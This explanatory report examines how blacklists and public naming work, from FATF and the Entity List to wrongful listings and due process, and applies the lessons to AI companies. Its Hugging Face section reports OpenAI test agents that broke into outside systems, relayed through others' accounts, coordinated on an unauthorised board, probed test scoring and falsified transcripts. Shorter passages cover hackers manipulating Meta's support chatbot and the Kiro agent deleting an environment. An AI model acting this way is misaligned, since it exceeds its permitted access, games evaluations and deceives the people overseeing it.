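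Most listed countries reform, at least on paper. According to figures reproduced in *Black and grey lists*, by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories by October 2024, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process. *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002) reports that most of the nearly twenty places on FATF's first list, in 2000, passed new laws against money laundering within two years. These counts have no comparison group, and some countries would have legislated anyway. Morse (2019) provides stronger evidence in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, finding that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing.

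Passing a law is easier than catching money launderers. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) cites research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, and stresses that its own results do not show any reduction in crime. An AI company under similar pressure might publish a safety policy and appoint a compliance officer without making its systems any safer. FATF's visits are a partial safeguard because someone other than the listed country checks the reforms.

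### Does the money leave?

Morse attributes the reforms to international banks, which moved resources away from listed countries. The grey list is a good test of this idea because it carries no legal ban, so if money leaves, the cause must be stigma or excess caution. Estimates of how much money leaves differ widely.

| Research | What it measured | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) | Number of payments received from abroad | Down 7 to 10% |
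| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Down 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The 7.6 per cent figure comes from a paper for the International Monetary Fund, which White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* summarises. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is smaller partly because they tried to isolate the additional effect of the public announcement. Banks learn about a country's weaknesses during the evaluation and may withdraw before any listing. For a country with an annual GDP of $40bn, their estimate would mean a loss of $130m to $260m a quarter. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and on those most open to trade and foreign capital.

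Other researchers doubt that listing drives money away at all. FATF lists countries with weak controls, which might lose investment even if they weren't listed. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that support earlier doubts about the role of markets. Later tests found no significant link between listing and bank liabilities, share and bond flows, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One explanation is that banks already face dozens of competing lists and buy much more detailed information about individual clients from specialist firms, so they learn little from a warning about a whole country.

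Even if a listing does no financial harm, governments may reform because they believe it will. This fits the Slovenian tax debtors in van Erp's survey, who paid before the first list appeared. Measuring the losses of listed parties can therefore understate a list's effect, because those who feared it most reformed in time to stay off it.

### A stated way off the list

A listed party has a reason to reform only if reform is likely to get it off the list. Suppose a listed AI company expects to lose $20m a year for the next five years, $100m in all, and reform would cost $30m. If reform guaranteed removal and all the lost business came back, the company would gain $70m by reforming. But Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that countries leaving the grey list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of their lost inflows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. At that rate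 the company would recover $40m to $70m, which still justifies reform. If it thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of removal, however, the expected recovery falls to between $10m and $17.5m, less than reform would cost.

The grey list raises the chance of removal by specifying the required reforms in advance. The World Bank's blacklist of corrupt contractors instead excludes a company for a set period, and the Bank can also require the company to adopt a compliance programme before they work together again.

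Packin and Jabotinsky note that an easy exit makes a listing less frightening to those not yet on it. But the steps for getting off a list can be clear without being easy, as they were for Monaco, which knew what it had to do and still needed 28 months to do it.

The Entity List offers much less certainty. A company may ask for removal, but the government departments that run the list need only a majority vote to add a name and must be unanimous to remove one. Companies can also sue, as Xiaomi and Anthropic have done over other American lists. The published reason for an entry is usually a sentence or two, with no plan of action. Still, companies have sometimes got off the list by reforming. In February 2024 the Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a Canadian network technology company, because Egypt's government had used its products to monitor and censor the web. The department removed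 it that October, after the company had left 32 countries and promised to leave 24 more, including Egypt. Sandvine was a Western company that stood to lose a great deal if cut off from the American market, and its own government did not want it to keep selling to Egypt.

### Surveillance companies on the Entity List

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, accusing them of involvement in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and related government institutions, and the other eight were companies, including the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii and the camera maker Hikvision. *Gender Shades* had named Megvii a year earlier for its program's errors on darker-skinned women, and Megvii had improved the program within months.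 The Commerce Department's complaint concerned how customers used Megvii's technology, not its accuracy.

The listing did not stop the two companies with the best public accounts from growing.

| Revenue, billions of yuan | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | 1.85 | 4.70 | 3.77 |
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 81.4 | 92.5 |

These figures do not prove that the listing was harmless, because the Chinese companies might have grown faster without it. Ahn and Ludema could compare sanctioned Russian companies with similar unsanctioned ones, but no equally good comparison exists for companies that dominated their industry in China. SenseTime's fall after 2021 is more likely due to Chinese local governments, which had been buying its city surveillance systems, running short of money.

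Megvii suffered more visibly. It had applied to sell shares in Hong Kong six weeks before it was blacklisted. The application lapsed in early 2020, and the company later withdrew a second one in Shanghai. In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime days before the company's share sale in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, found replacement investors and raised about $740m before the end of the month. Nine large investors, some backed by the Chinese state, took about two-thirds of the shares, an example of the shielding that Ahn and Ludema describe in Russia.

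Some suppliers also stayed. The rules cover foreign-made goods only if those goods contain enough American technology, and the Commerce Department can license other sales. *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) treats American companies' responses to the Entity List as a choice. Existing suppliers may stay or leave, and companies that did not previously supply a listed customer may start. Hikvision had also had time to prepare, because newspapers reported in May 2019 that Washington was considering action against it. It responded to the threat of a listing by stockpiling parts, and by the end of that year its inventories were about twice as large as a year before.

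There is some evidence that companies improved their conduct. SenseTime sold its majority stake in a Xinjiang policing venture in April 2019, after critical press coverage, and the American government still listed it six months later. The government may have had other evidence, but rivals have little reason to leave Xinjiang if a company that does so is listed anyway. Hikvision hired an American law firm to review its Xinjiang contracts and adopted a human rights policy. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2024 that Hikvision was ending contracts in the region held by five subsidiaries, which the Commerce Department had added to the list in 2023. This is weak evidence that the list worked, because it came five years after the parent company's listing and the contracts may have had little time left to run. Still, as with the grey list, the change followed a complaint specific enough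 to act on.

None of the three companies had come off the Entity List by the end of 2025. SenseTime has since become mainly a generative AI business. SenseTime (2026) reported a profit of 620m yuan for the first half of 2026, its first since going public, with generative AI providing nearly 80 per cent of revenue. In November it reported revenue of 3.79bn yuan for the first nine months, up 30.4 per cent on the year before. But the half-year profit came from investments while the main business was still losing money, according to TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*, and SenseTime's own adjusted accounts show a loss of 390m yuan. On 27 August its shares fell as low as HK$1.42, against an initial price of HK$3.85.

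The decline in city contracts and the worldwide demand for generative AI would have pushed SenseTime away from surveillance even without a US listing, so its move is not clear evidence that the listing had the effect Washington wanted. A listing can also make such a shift harder, because exporters need a licence to send a listed company the chips that train large models.

### China's lists of apps

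Chinese regulators also publish blacklists, which have a much clearer effect on the companies they name. Since 2019, several agencies have named mobile apps that collect personal data unlawfully. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology begins with a private warning. It then names the apps whose makers have not fixed the problem, sets a deadline, and orders app stores to remove those that miss it. This process resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure but ends with a heavier penalty.

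The ministry's first list, in December 2019, named 41 apps, including Tencent's messaging service QQ, and gave their makers until the end of the month to fix the problems. In early January the ministry ordered app stores to remove three of them. The other 38 had presumably satisfied the testers. Another regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, named 105 apps in May 2021, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Microsoft's LinkedIn, and allowed 15 working days for corrections. Microsoft closed LinkedIn's Chinese social network later that year, citing a more difficult operating environment. The app list was only one of several pressures on it, but a company that earns most of its money elsewhere can leave a market instead of reforming.

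AI chatbots were added to the lists in May 2025, when a national cybersecurity notification centre named 35 apps. It said that Zhipu's Qingyan collected more personal information than users had authorised, and that Moonshot's Kimi collected information with no direct connection to its functions. Both chatbots stayed on the market. Stores take down apps that fail a later test, so the makers probably corrected the faults, although the public cannot see what they changed.

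Embarrassment probably doesn't account for much of this compliance. A Chinese app that disappears from the app stores loses most of its new users, so a company would comply even if no customer read the list. The complaints are also easy to remedy, often with a software update. The lists protect people from companies rather than from the state. No Chinese regulator has named SenseTime or Hikvision for watching people in Xinjiang, where the state was the customer.

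### When a listing becomes an honour

A foreign government listed SenseTime for work the company did for its own government, and research on human rights suggests that this kind of pressure may work poorly. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton examined criticism of 145 countries by the United Nations, Amnesty International and the Western press between 1975 and 2000. Governments that were criticised often continued or even increased some abuses afterwards, while improving on others. She argues that some governments can pass a law more easily than they can control their police, and that others use abuses strategically, for instance by holding the elections that foreigners demand while terrorising the people who might win them.

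A government that expects to become more brutal may also attract more criticism beforehand, so part of the pattern could arise without any backlash. But this does not as easily explain why laws improved while violence worsened. Shaming AI companies carries a similar risk, since a company criticised for one practice could correct it and make up the lost profit with a less visible one.

The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect depends on who does the shaming. Criticism from a friendly state threatens a relationship the target values, but friends rarely criticise because they value the relationship too. Rivals have little to lose and criticise freely, but the target's citizens tend to hear an attack on their country, so its leaders can gain support at home by refusing to give way. Terman's earlier work with Erik Voeten supports part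 of this. In a United Nations process where states comment on one another's human rights records, countries were more willing to accept a recommendation from a strategic partner than a similar one from another state.

Being blacklisted can also win a company customers at home. After the Commerce Department put the telephone maker Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, its smartphone shipments within China rose by 66 per cent in the third quarter compared with a year before, according to the research firm Canalys. Patriotic buying probably explains part of the rise, as does Huawei's decision to sell harder at home when its new phones lost Google's services abroad. Domestic support did not protect Huawei from legal restrictions for long. Washington tightened the limits on its chip supply in 2020, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

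American companies respond in the same way to Chinese lists. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American maker of AI-guided drones, after it sold some to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries. Its chief executive called the sanctions an attempt to eliminate the leading American drone company. That description was unlikely to hurt Skydio's standing with the US Army, one of its customers.

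A listing is most likely to become a badge of honour when it comes from a rival state, when the company's customers are at home, and when the company's own government wants the work done. The company is then constrained only by the ban itself and by the caution of foreign banks and suppliers. Its government may weaken those constraints too. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to help carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers discriminatory, and lets Chinese companies sue those that do, so a bank in Shanghai may face legal trouble whether or not it complies with a foreign listing.

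FATF has had less of this trouble because its list is harder to portray as one country's weapon. Members judge one another by a common set of rules, and the grey list has included rich European jurisdictions such as Monaco and FATF members such as South Africa and Turkey. Even so, FATF has had little success with the most isolated countries. Iran and North Korea remained on the black list in October 2026, subject to calls for countermeasures. Both already had so few ties to foreign banks that another warning could do them little more harm.

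## Naming the wrong party

A bank refuses a payment if the customer's name is on a sanctions list, whether or not it belongs there, so a wrong entry can do as much damage as a correct one. Audits, registries and news reports can also name the wrong party, though their readers are freer to doubt them. Accusers make this mistake in four main ways.

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
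| Wrong identity | The accuser names someone who did nothing, through a similar name or a clerical slip | A car buyer whom a credit report matched to a terrorist list |
| Wrong role | The accuser names a party that was involved but did not control what went wrong | Hackers listed as deployers of a chatbot they had tricked |
| Wrong cause | The accuser blames an AI system for harm that something else caused | A missile strike blamed on an AI model when old data was the likelier cause |
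| No identifiable party | Nobody can tell who built or used the system | An anonymous deepfake |

### The wrong person on a list

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car with his wife. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three major American credit reporting agencies, and told him he could not buy on credit because his name was on a government "terrorist list". According to SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court, TransUnion sold an extra service that alerted businesses when a customer's first and last names matched a name on the US Treasury's list of people with whom American companies may not deal. The service compared only names, so a different date of birth did not prevent a match. Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name, and TransUnion eventually removed the alert, according to Oyez, an archive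 of Supreme Court cases.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60m, which an appeals court cut to $40m, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). In June 2021, the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered a concrete harm and could seek damages in federal court. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files, and the majority compared them to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer.

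The distinction makes sense for reputation, since people cannot shun someone over an accusation they have not heard. But any of the 6,332 could have been treated as Ramirez was the next time they visited a car dealer. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate.

TransUnion had little commercial reason to be careful. Its customer was the dealer, who risked breaking the law if a real match was missed but lost at most one sale to a false match. Most of the harm from a false match fell on people like Ramirez, who weren't TransUnion's customers and so couldn't take their business elsewhere.

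Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, was on the US no-fly list because an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly, so better matching would not have helped her. The agent had identified the right woman but misread the instructions and ticked the boxes the opposite way round. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim because of the listing, although she was using a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. She sued in 2006. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath, and a federal judge ruled in her favour the following January.

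Secrecy helped the mistake last so long. The government does not publish the no-fly list and for years would not tell Ibrahim whether she was on it, so she could not point to the error. A public list does more damage to the reputation of someone wrongly named, but it lets that person see the entry and dispute it.

### Who ran the system

In 2026 hackers reportedly took over prominent Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email addresses attached to them. The targets included the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI Support Bot Reportedly Enabled Takeovers of High-Profile Instagram Accounts* lists Meta, Instagram and "hackers" as the system's deployers, and Meta, "chatbot developers" and "large language model developers" as its alleged developers.

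The hackers do not fit the database's own definition of a deployer, which *From Incidents to Insights* reproduces, because they were not responsible for the system in use. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes the event more accurately, as hackers exploiting a weakness in Meta's chatbot.

The label matters because only the party that controls a system can fix it. Meta could limit what its chatbot was allowed to change, while the hackers had no reason to and the unnamed developers of other chatbots had no power to. Such errors also distort counts of incidents by company. To compare companies, *Whose Risks Count?* split each incident equally among its deployers. Under the database's labels, the hackers could have been assigned a third of this incident. The paper instead used language models to determine the roles from the records and news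 articles.

Even then, it was hard to tell who had built a system and who had deployed it, especially who had deployed it. When two models independently labelled the same sample of incidents, agreement between their labels was 0.86 to 0.92 for developers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

In one of the paper's examples, a researcher ran photographs of professional basketball players through emotion recognition software from Microsoft and Face++, and found that it assigned more anger and other negative emotions to black players' faces. The paper labels the two companies as providers and the researcher as deployer, which is an odd result of a reasonable definition. The paper attributes the incident to Microsoft, but a careless reader of the labels could blame the researcher, who exposed the fault.

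### Blaming the AI

On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, according to Iranian authorities. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the strike to an error by a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude", the model made by Anthropic. The suspicion had some basis, because the military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, used Claude, which reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

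But The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had considered whether AI was at fault, and that officials thought this unlikely and suspected human error. They said Claude helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Human Rights Watch (2026), summarising the same report, says officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the naval base that was the target. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed human error. Later reporting by the Los Angeles Times, summarised by The Decoder, added that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unheeded and the military's systems did not share data with one another.

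This falls short of a formal clearance because the findings were preliminary, many of the sources were anonymous, and the military was investigating itself. Just Security, a website on national security law, noted that the inquiry was still considering whether an AI-assisted system, human failure or both were to blame. An AI system that draws on an outdated database can pass on the database's mistakes, so human error at the start does not rule out a contribution from AI later. Still, the US military chose the target and fired the missile in either case, and pressure on Anthropic would not have updated the military's data or delivered the analyst's note.

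The OECD's entry is dated 18 March, a week after the New York Times article. Software writes these summaries, and it may have merged two stories about the same company, because part of the entry's explanation concerns Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The OECD does not vouch for its entries, but a reader who sees only the summary would think that Claude caused the deaths.

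A company's denial is weaker evidence than an outside inquiry. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had a 13-hour outage in December 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, anonymous employees told the *Financial Times* that the company's AI coding assistant, Kiro, had caused it by deciding to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed human error. Amazon is responsible on either account, since it both makes Kiro and used it here. The dispute matters mainly to other companies considering whether to trust Kiro with their systems, and Amazon has a commercial interest in their decision.

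### Nobody to name

Often there is no company to accuse. *Whose Risks Count?* includes 3,828 incidents of malicious use of AI, such as scams and deepfakes. The records for 1,706 of them (45 per cent) named no organisation that had built or deployed the system. This is partly because the EU AI Act does not count a person using an AI tool privately as a deployer, so when a scammer clones a voice at home, the deployer field is empty. The developer field is also empty unless somebody identifies the tool.

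When the developer of an AI system is unknown, the AI Incident Database sometimes names a category instead. For example, its list of entities gives "large language model developers" as the developer in a case where hackers suspected of links to China reportedly used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. This avoids guessing, but it puts no more pressure on one developer than on another.

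Missing names also bias the record against companies whose products are easy to trace. Suppose two developers sell image generators that criminals misuse equally often, but only one adds a hidden mark to its images. Journalists can identify that developer but not its rival, so the registry makes the more responsible company look worse. A registry could reduce this bias by listing, beside each company's total, the number of similar incidents with no known developer.

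### How Hugging Face identified its attacker

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did not at first know whom to name for a break-in to its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder was an autonomous AI system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was behind them. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safety rules someone had bypassed or an openly available one without restrictions.

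Both suggestions were wrong. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing internally, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), they had also used other people's accounts on outside services, one of them as a relay. An investigator who traced the attack back only one step might have accused another victim.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's records also contained the same outside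 account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI publicly named its own models on 21 July, five days after the first disclosure.

The identification was firm because records kept separately by the victim and the source matched in three places. It also depended on OpenAI's willingness to compare them. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and the server name might eventually have led investigators to OpenAI, but probably not within five days.

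Finding out what the agents had done, and why, took much longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

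To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had correctly named itself, but its first statement appears to have misdescribed the motive. It said that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions, while METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

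METR's report has limits too. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material because there was so much of it. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope and could remove non-public information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note saying so. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Investigators who need the accused company's permission have a reason to be lenient, and METR admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment during editing.

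The investigation did not cover the role of training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By comparison, the AI Incident Database's entry on Meta's chatbot rests on two news articles. Those may be enough to establish that an event occurred and whose product was involved, but not to divide blame among several companies.

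### How a list fills up with innocent names

Even an accurate detection process can name mostly innocent parties if violators are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 AI deployments break a rule, and that the process catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It names 90 guilty parties and 198 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the names on the list are wrong. If 1,000 deployments broke the rule, the same process would name 900 guilty parties and 180 innocent ones.

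A second check can remove most of the innocent parties. If human reviewers examined the 288 names and kept 90 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent, the list would shrink to 81 guilty parties and about 10 innocent ones. The reviewers would need a different kind of evidence from that used in the first round, or they would tend to repeat its mistakes.

False accusations also change the first section's inequality, which assumed that a company that behaves well loses nothing. Let q be the chance that an accuser names an innocent company. A violator expects to lose p(F + R), and an innocent company expects to lose q(F + R). Only the difference gives a company a reason to behave, so the condition for deterrence becomes

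(p − q)(F + R) ≥ G

The hypothetical developer in the first section had p = 0.2, F = $5m and G = $10m, so R had to reach $45m. If q is 0.05, F + R must reach $10m divided by 0.15, which raises the required R to about $62m. If q is 0.1, R must be $95m. If q equals p, no loss is large enough, because good conduct no longer lowers the risk of being named. Exempting innocent companies from the fine would reduce the required R only slightly, to $60m at q = 0.05.

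Errors also reduce R itself. In Fluet and Mungan's model, R depends on the gap between the share of violators among named companies and the share among the others. Suppose half of all companies skip their safety tests and an error-free process produces an R of $45m. The table extends the calculation to a loose process and to a strict one, which demands more evidence and so catches fewer violators but names fewer innocent companies.

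| Invented process | p | q | Violators among those named | Violators among the rest | R | Extra expected loss from skipping tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.20 | 0 | 100% | 44% | $45m | $10m |
| Loose | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% | $27.8m | $4.9m |
| Strict | 0.15 | 0.01 | 94% | 46% | $38.5m | $6.1m |

The strict process catches a quarter fewer violators than the loose one but deters more, because outsiders have better reason to believe its accusations. If R stayed at $45m under both, the loose process would deter slightly more. The case for demanding stronger evidence therefore depends partly on whether audiences notice false accusations, and they may not if corrections get less attention than the original story. Neither process offsets the $10m gain by itself. With these reputational losses, the fine would have to rise from $5m to about $33m under the strict process and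 $39m under the loose one.

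## What a named party is owed

An accused company usually knows whether it ran the system, so asking it before publication is one of the easiest ways to avoid naming the wrong party. Asking first is also part of fair procedure, which American lawyers call due process. Courts in the United States and Europe developed the relevant rules mainly in cases about government lists, but auditors, campaigners and private registries answer mostly to defamation law.

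### Seven elements of fair procedure

1. Notice. The accuser tells the party that it intends to name it. Without notice, a party may be unable to dispute the entry, as happened to Rahinah Ibrahim.
2. Reasons. The accusation is specific enough to answer. A company can do little with the charge that it "uses AI irresponsibly", but it can check a claim that its software rejected 60 job applicants in May because of their age.
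3. Evidence. The party sees the material behind the accusation, or a summary if some of it has to stay secret.
4. A chance to reply before publication. Once an accusation is public, the accuser has a position to defend.
5. An independent reviewer. Somebody who did not build the case has the power to reject it.
6. Correction. The accuser tells everyone who received a false entry that it was false. If TransUnion had only deleted an alert from its own files, a car dealer who had already read the alert would not have known.
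7. A way off the list. The accuser states what a party must do to have its name removed.

Correction is for a party that never belonged on the list, while removal is for one that has since changed its conduct.

### When American law requires a hearing

In 1947 the US Attorney General drew up a list of organisations he considered subversive, to be used to check the loyalty of federal employees. He held no hearings. Three of the organisations sued, including a charity that helped refugees from Franco's Spain, and in *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951) the Supreme Court sided with them by five votes to three. The five gave different reasons. Justice Felix Frankfurter, one of the five, wrote that nobody had found a better way to reach the truth than to give a person facing serious loss "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

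In two cases, the Supreme Court decided when the government must offer a person a hearing before publicly naming them. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted signs in every liquor shop in town forbidding sales to a woman because of her drinking. The Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing first. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent about 800 shopkeepers a leaflet of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, whom no court had convicted. The Court ruled against Davis, holding that damage to reputation alone does not trigger the constitutional right to a hearing. It distinguished his case from Constantineau's because the signs had also taken away her legal right to buy liquor, and it noted that Davis could sue for defamation under state law.

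Lawyers call the resulting test "stigma-plus". If a state agency published a list of AI companies with poor safety records but attached no legal consequence to it, the Constitution would probably not require a hearing for those companies unless the stigma all but shut them out of their line of business. If the same list barred them from public contracts, the agency would have to give them a hearing first. The Constitution therefore restrains naming and shaming least when the only penalty is damage to reputation. Employers that OSHA names are in this position. They can contest a citation before an independent commission, but OSHA may issue its press release without waiting for them to do so.

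Two rulings by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, show how much depends on the "plus". Both concerned the Defense Department's public list of "Chinese military companies". In another company's case, *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) likens a listing to a scarlet letter and notes that Congress meant it partly to warn others away. On 14 August 2026, Garcia (2026), writing for the appeals court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, rejected a due process claim by the drone maker DJI. The department had listed DJI three times without advance notice, and two large customers had stopped buying. But DJI argued only that the label had broadly shut it out of its trade, and it still held about 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market.

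Four days later Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for driverless cars. Hesai argued, as DJI had not, that listed companies automatically lose the right to compete for certain government contracts. The department therefore had to tell Hesai of its plan, show it the unclassified evidence and consider a written reply before listing it. The department objected that Hesai had not said what it would have argued. The court replied that nobody could know what difference a reply would have made, since Hesai had not seen the evidence in time to answer it.

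The court ruled for Hesai and sent the case back to the Department of Defense, but left the company on the list, citing national security. By then the department's *Notice of Chinese military companies operating in the United States* (2026) had listed Hesai again, this time giving reasons, as Congress had required in 2024.

DJI won on a different point. The department had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The appeals court held that the lower court was wrong to find support for that claim in the unclassified record.

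The listing of the phone maker Xiaomi also failed because the evidence was weak. In January 2021 the Defense Department called it a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The department relied largely on an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from a Chinese ministry and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the same award and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He blocked the ban in March, days before it was due to take effect, and in May the department agreed to remove Xiaomi. Notice and a chance to reply might have spared both sides the lawsuit, but Xiaomi was removed because a judge had the power to reject the evidence.

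### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. The European Union froze his assets, as the UN's decision required, and nobody showed him the evidence.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. It annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets because he had been given no chance to defend himself, but kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix its procedure. The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's summary of reasons, took his comments and listed him again.

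The first judgment gave Kadi notice and a chance to reply, but this changed nothing because the Commission had no evidence of its own and deferred to the UN. He sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled on the evidence itself. It held that the authorities had to prove at least one specific reason with supporting facts, and that Kadi did not have to prove his innocence. It found that none of the reasons against him met that standard.

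Pressure from cases like Kadi's led the Security Council to create an Ombudsperson for this list in December 2009. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments, meets the petitioner where possible and reports to the committee on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Before then, a single member could block a removal.

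By the early 2020s the committee had granted most of the petitions that went through the process, and about 60 people and more than 20 organisations had left the list that way. Kadi left it in 2012, before his second court victory. These removals suggest that the committee had been keeping names on the list that it could not justify under review. They do not prove that so many listings were wrong from the start, since the Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified now, and people with strong cases are more likely to petition. The process covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, and one Ombudsperson resigned in 2021 after complaining that the office was not independent enough.

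### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government applied a label designed for hostile suppliers to Anthropic, an American AI developer. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

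According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. It refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He called the decision final.

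The department gave its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March but saw the memorandum only after it had sued.

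The department relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that under the 2018 law, a company that objects must file its challenge in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
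| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Notice | Required before the decision | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Position in late November 2026 | Label set aside | Label in force, with a request for rehearing undecided |

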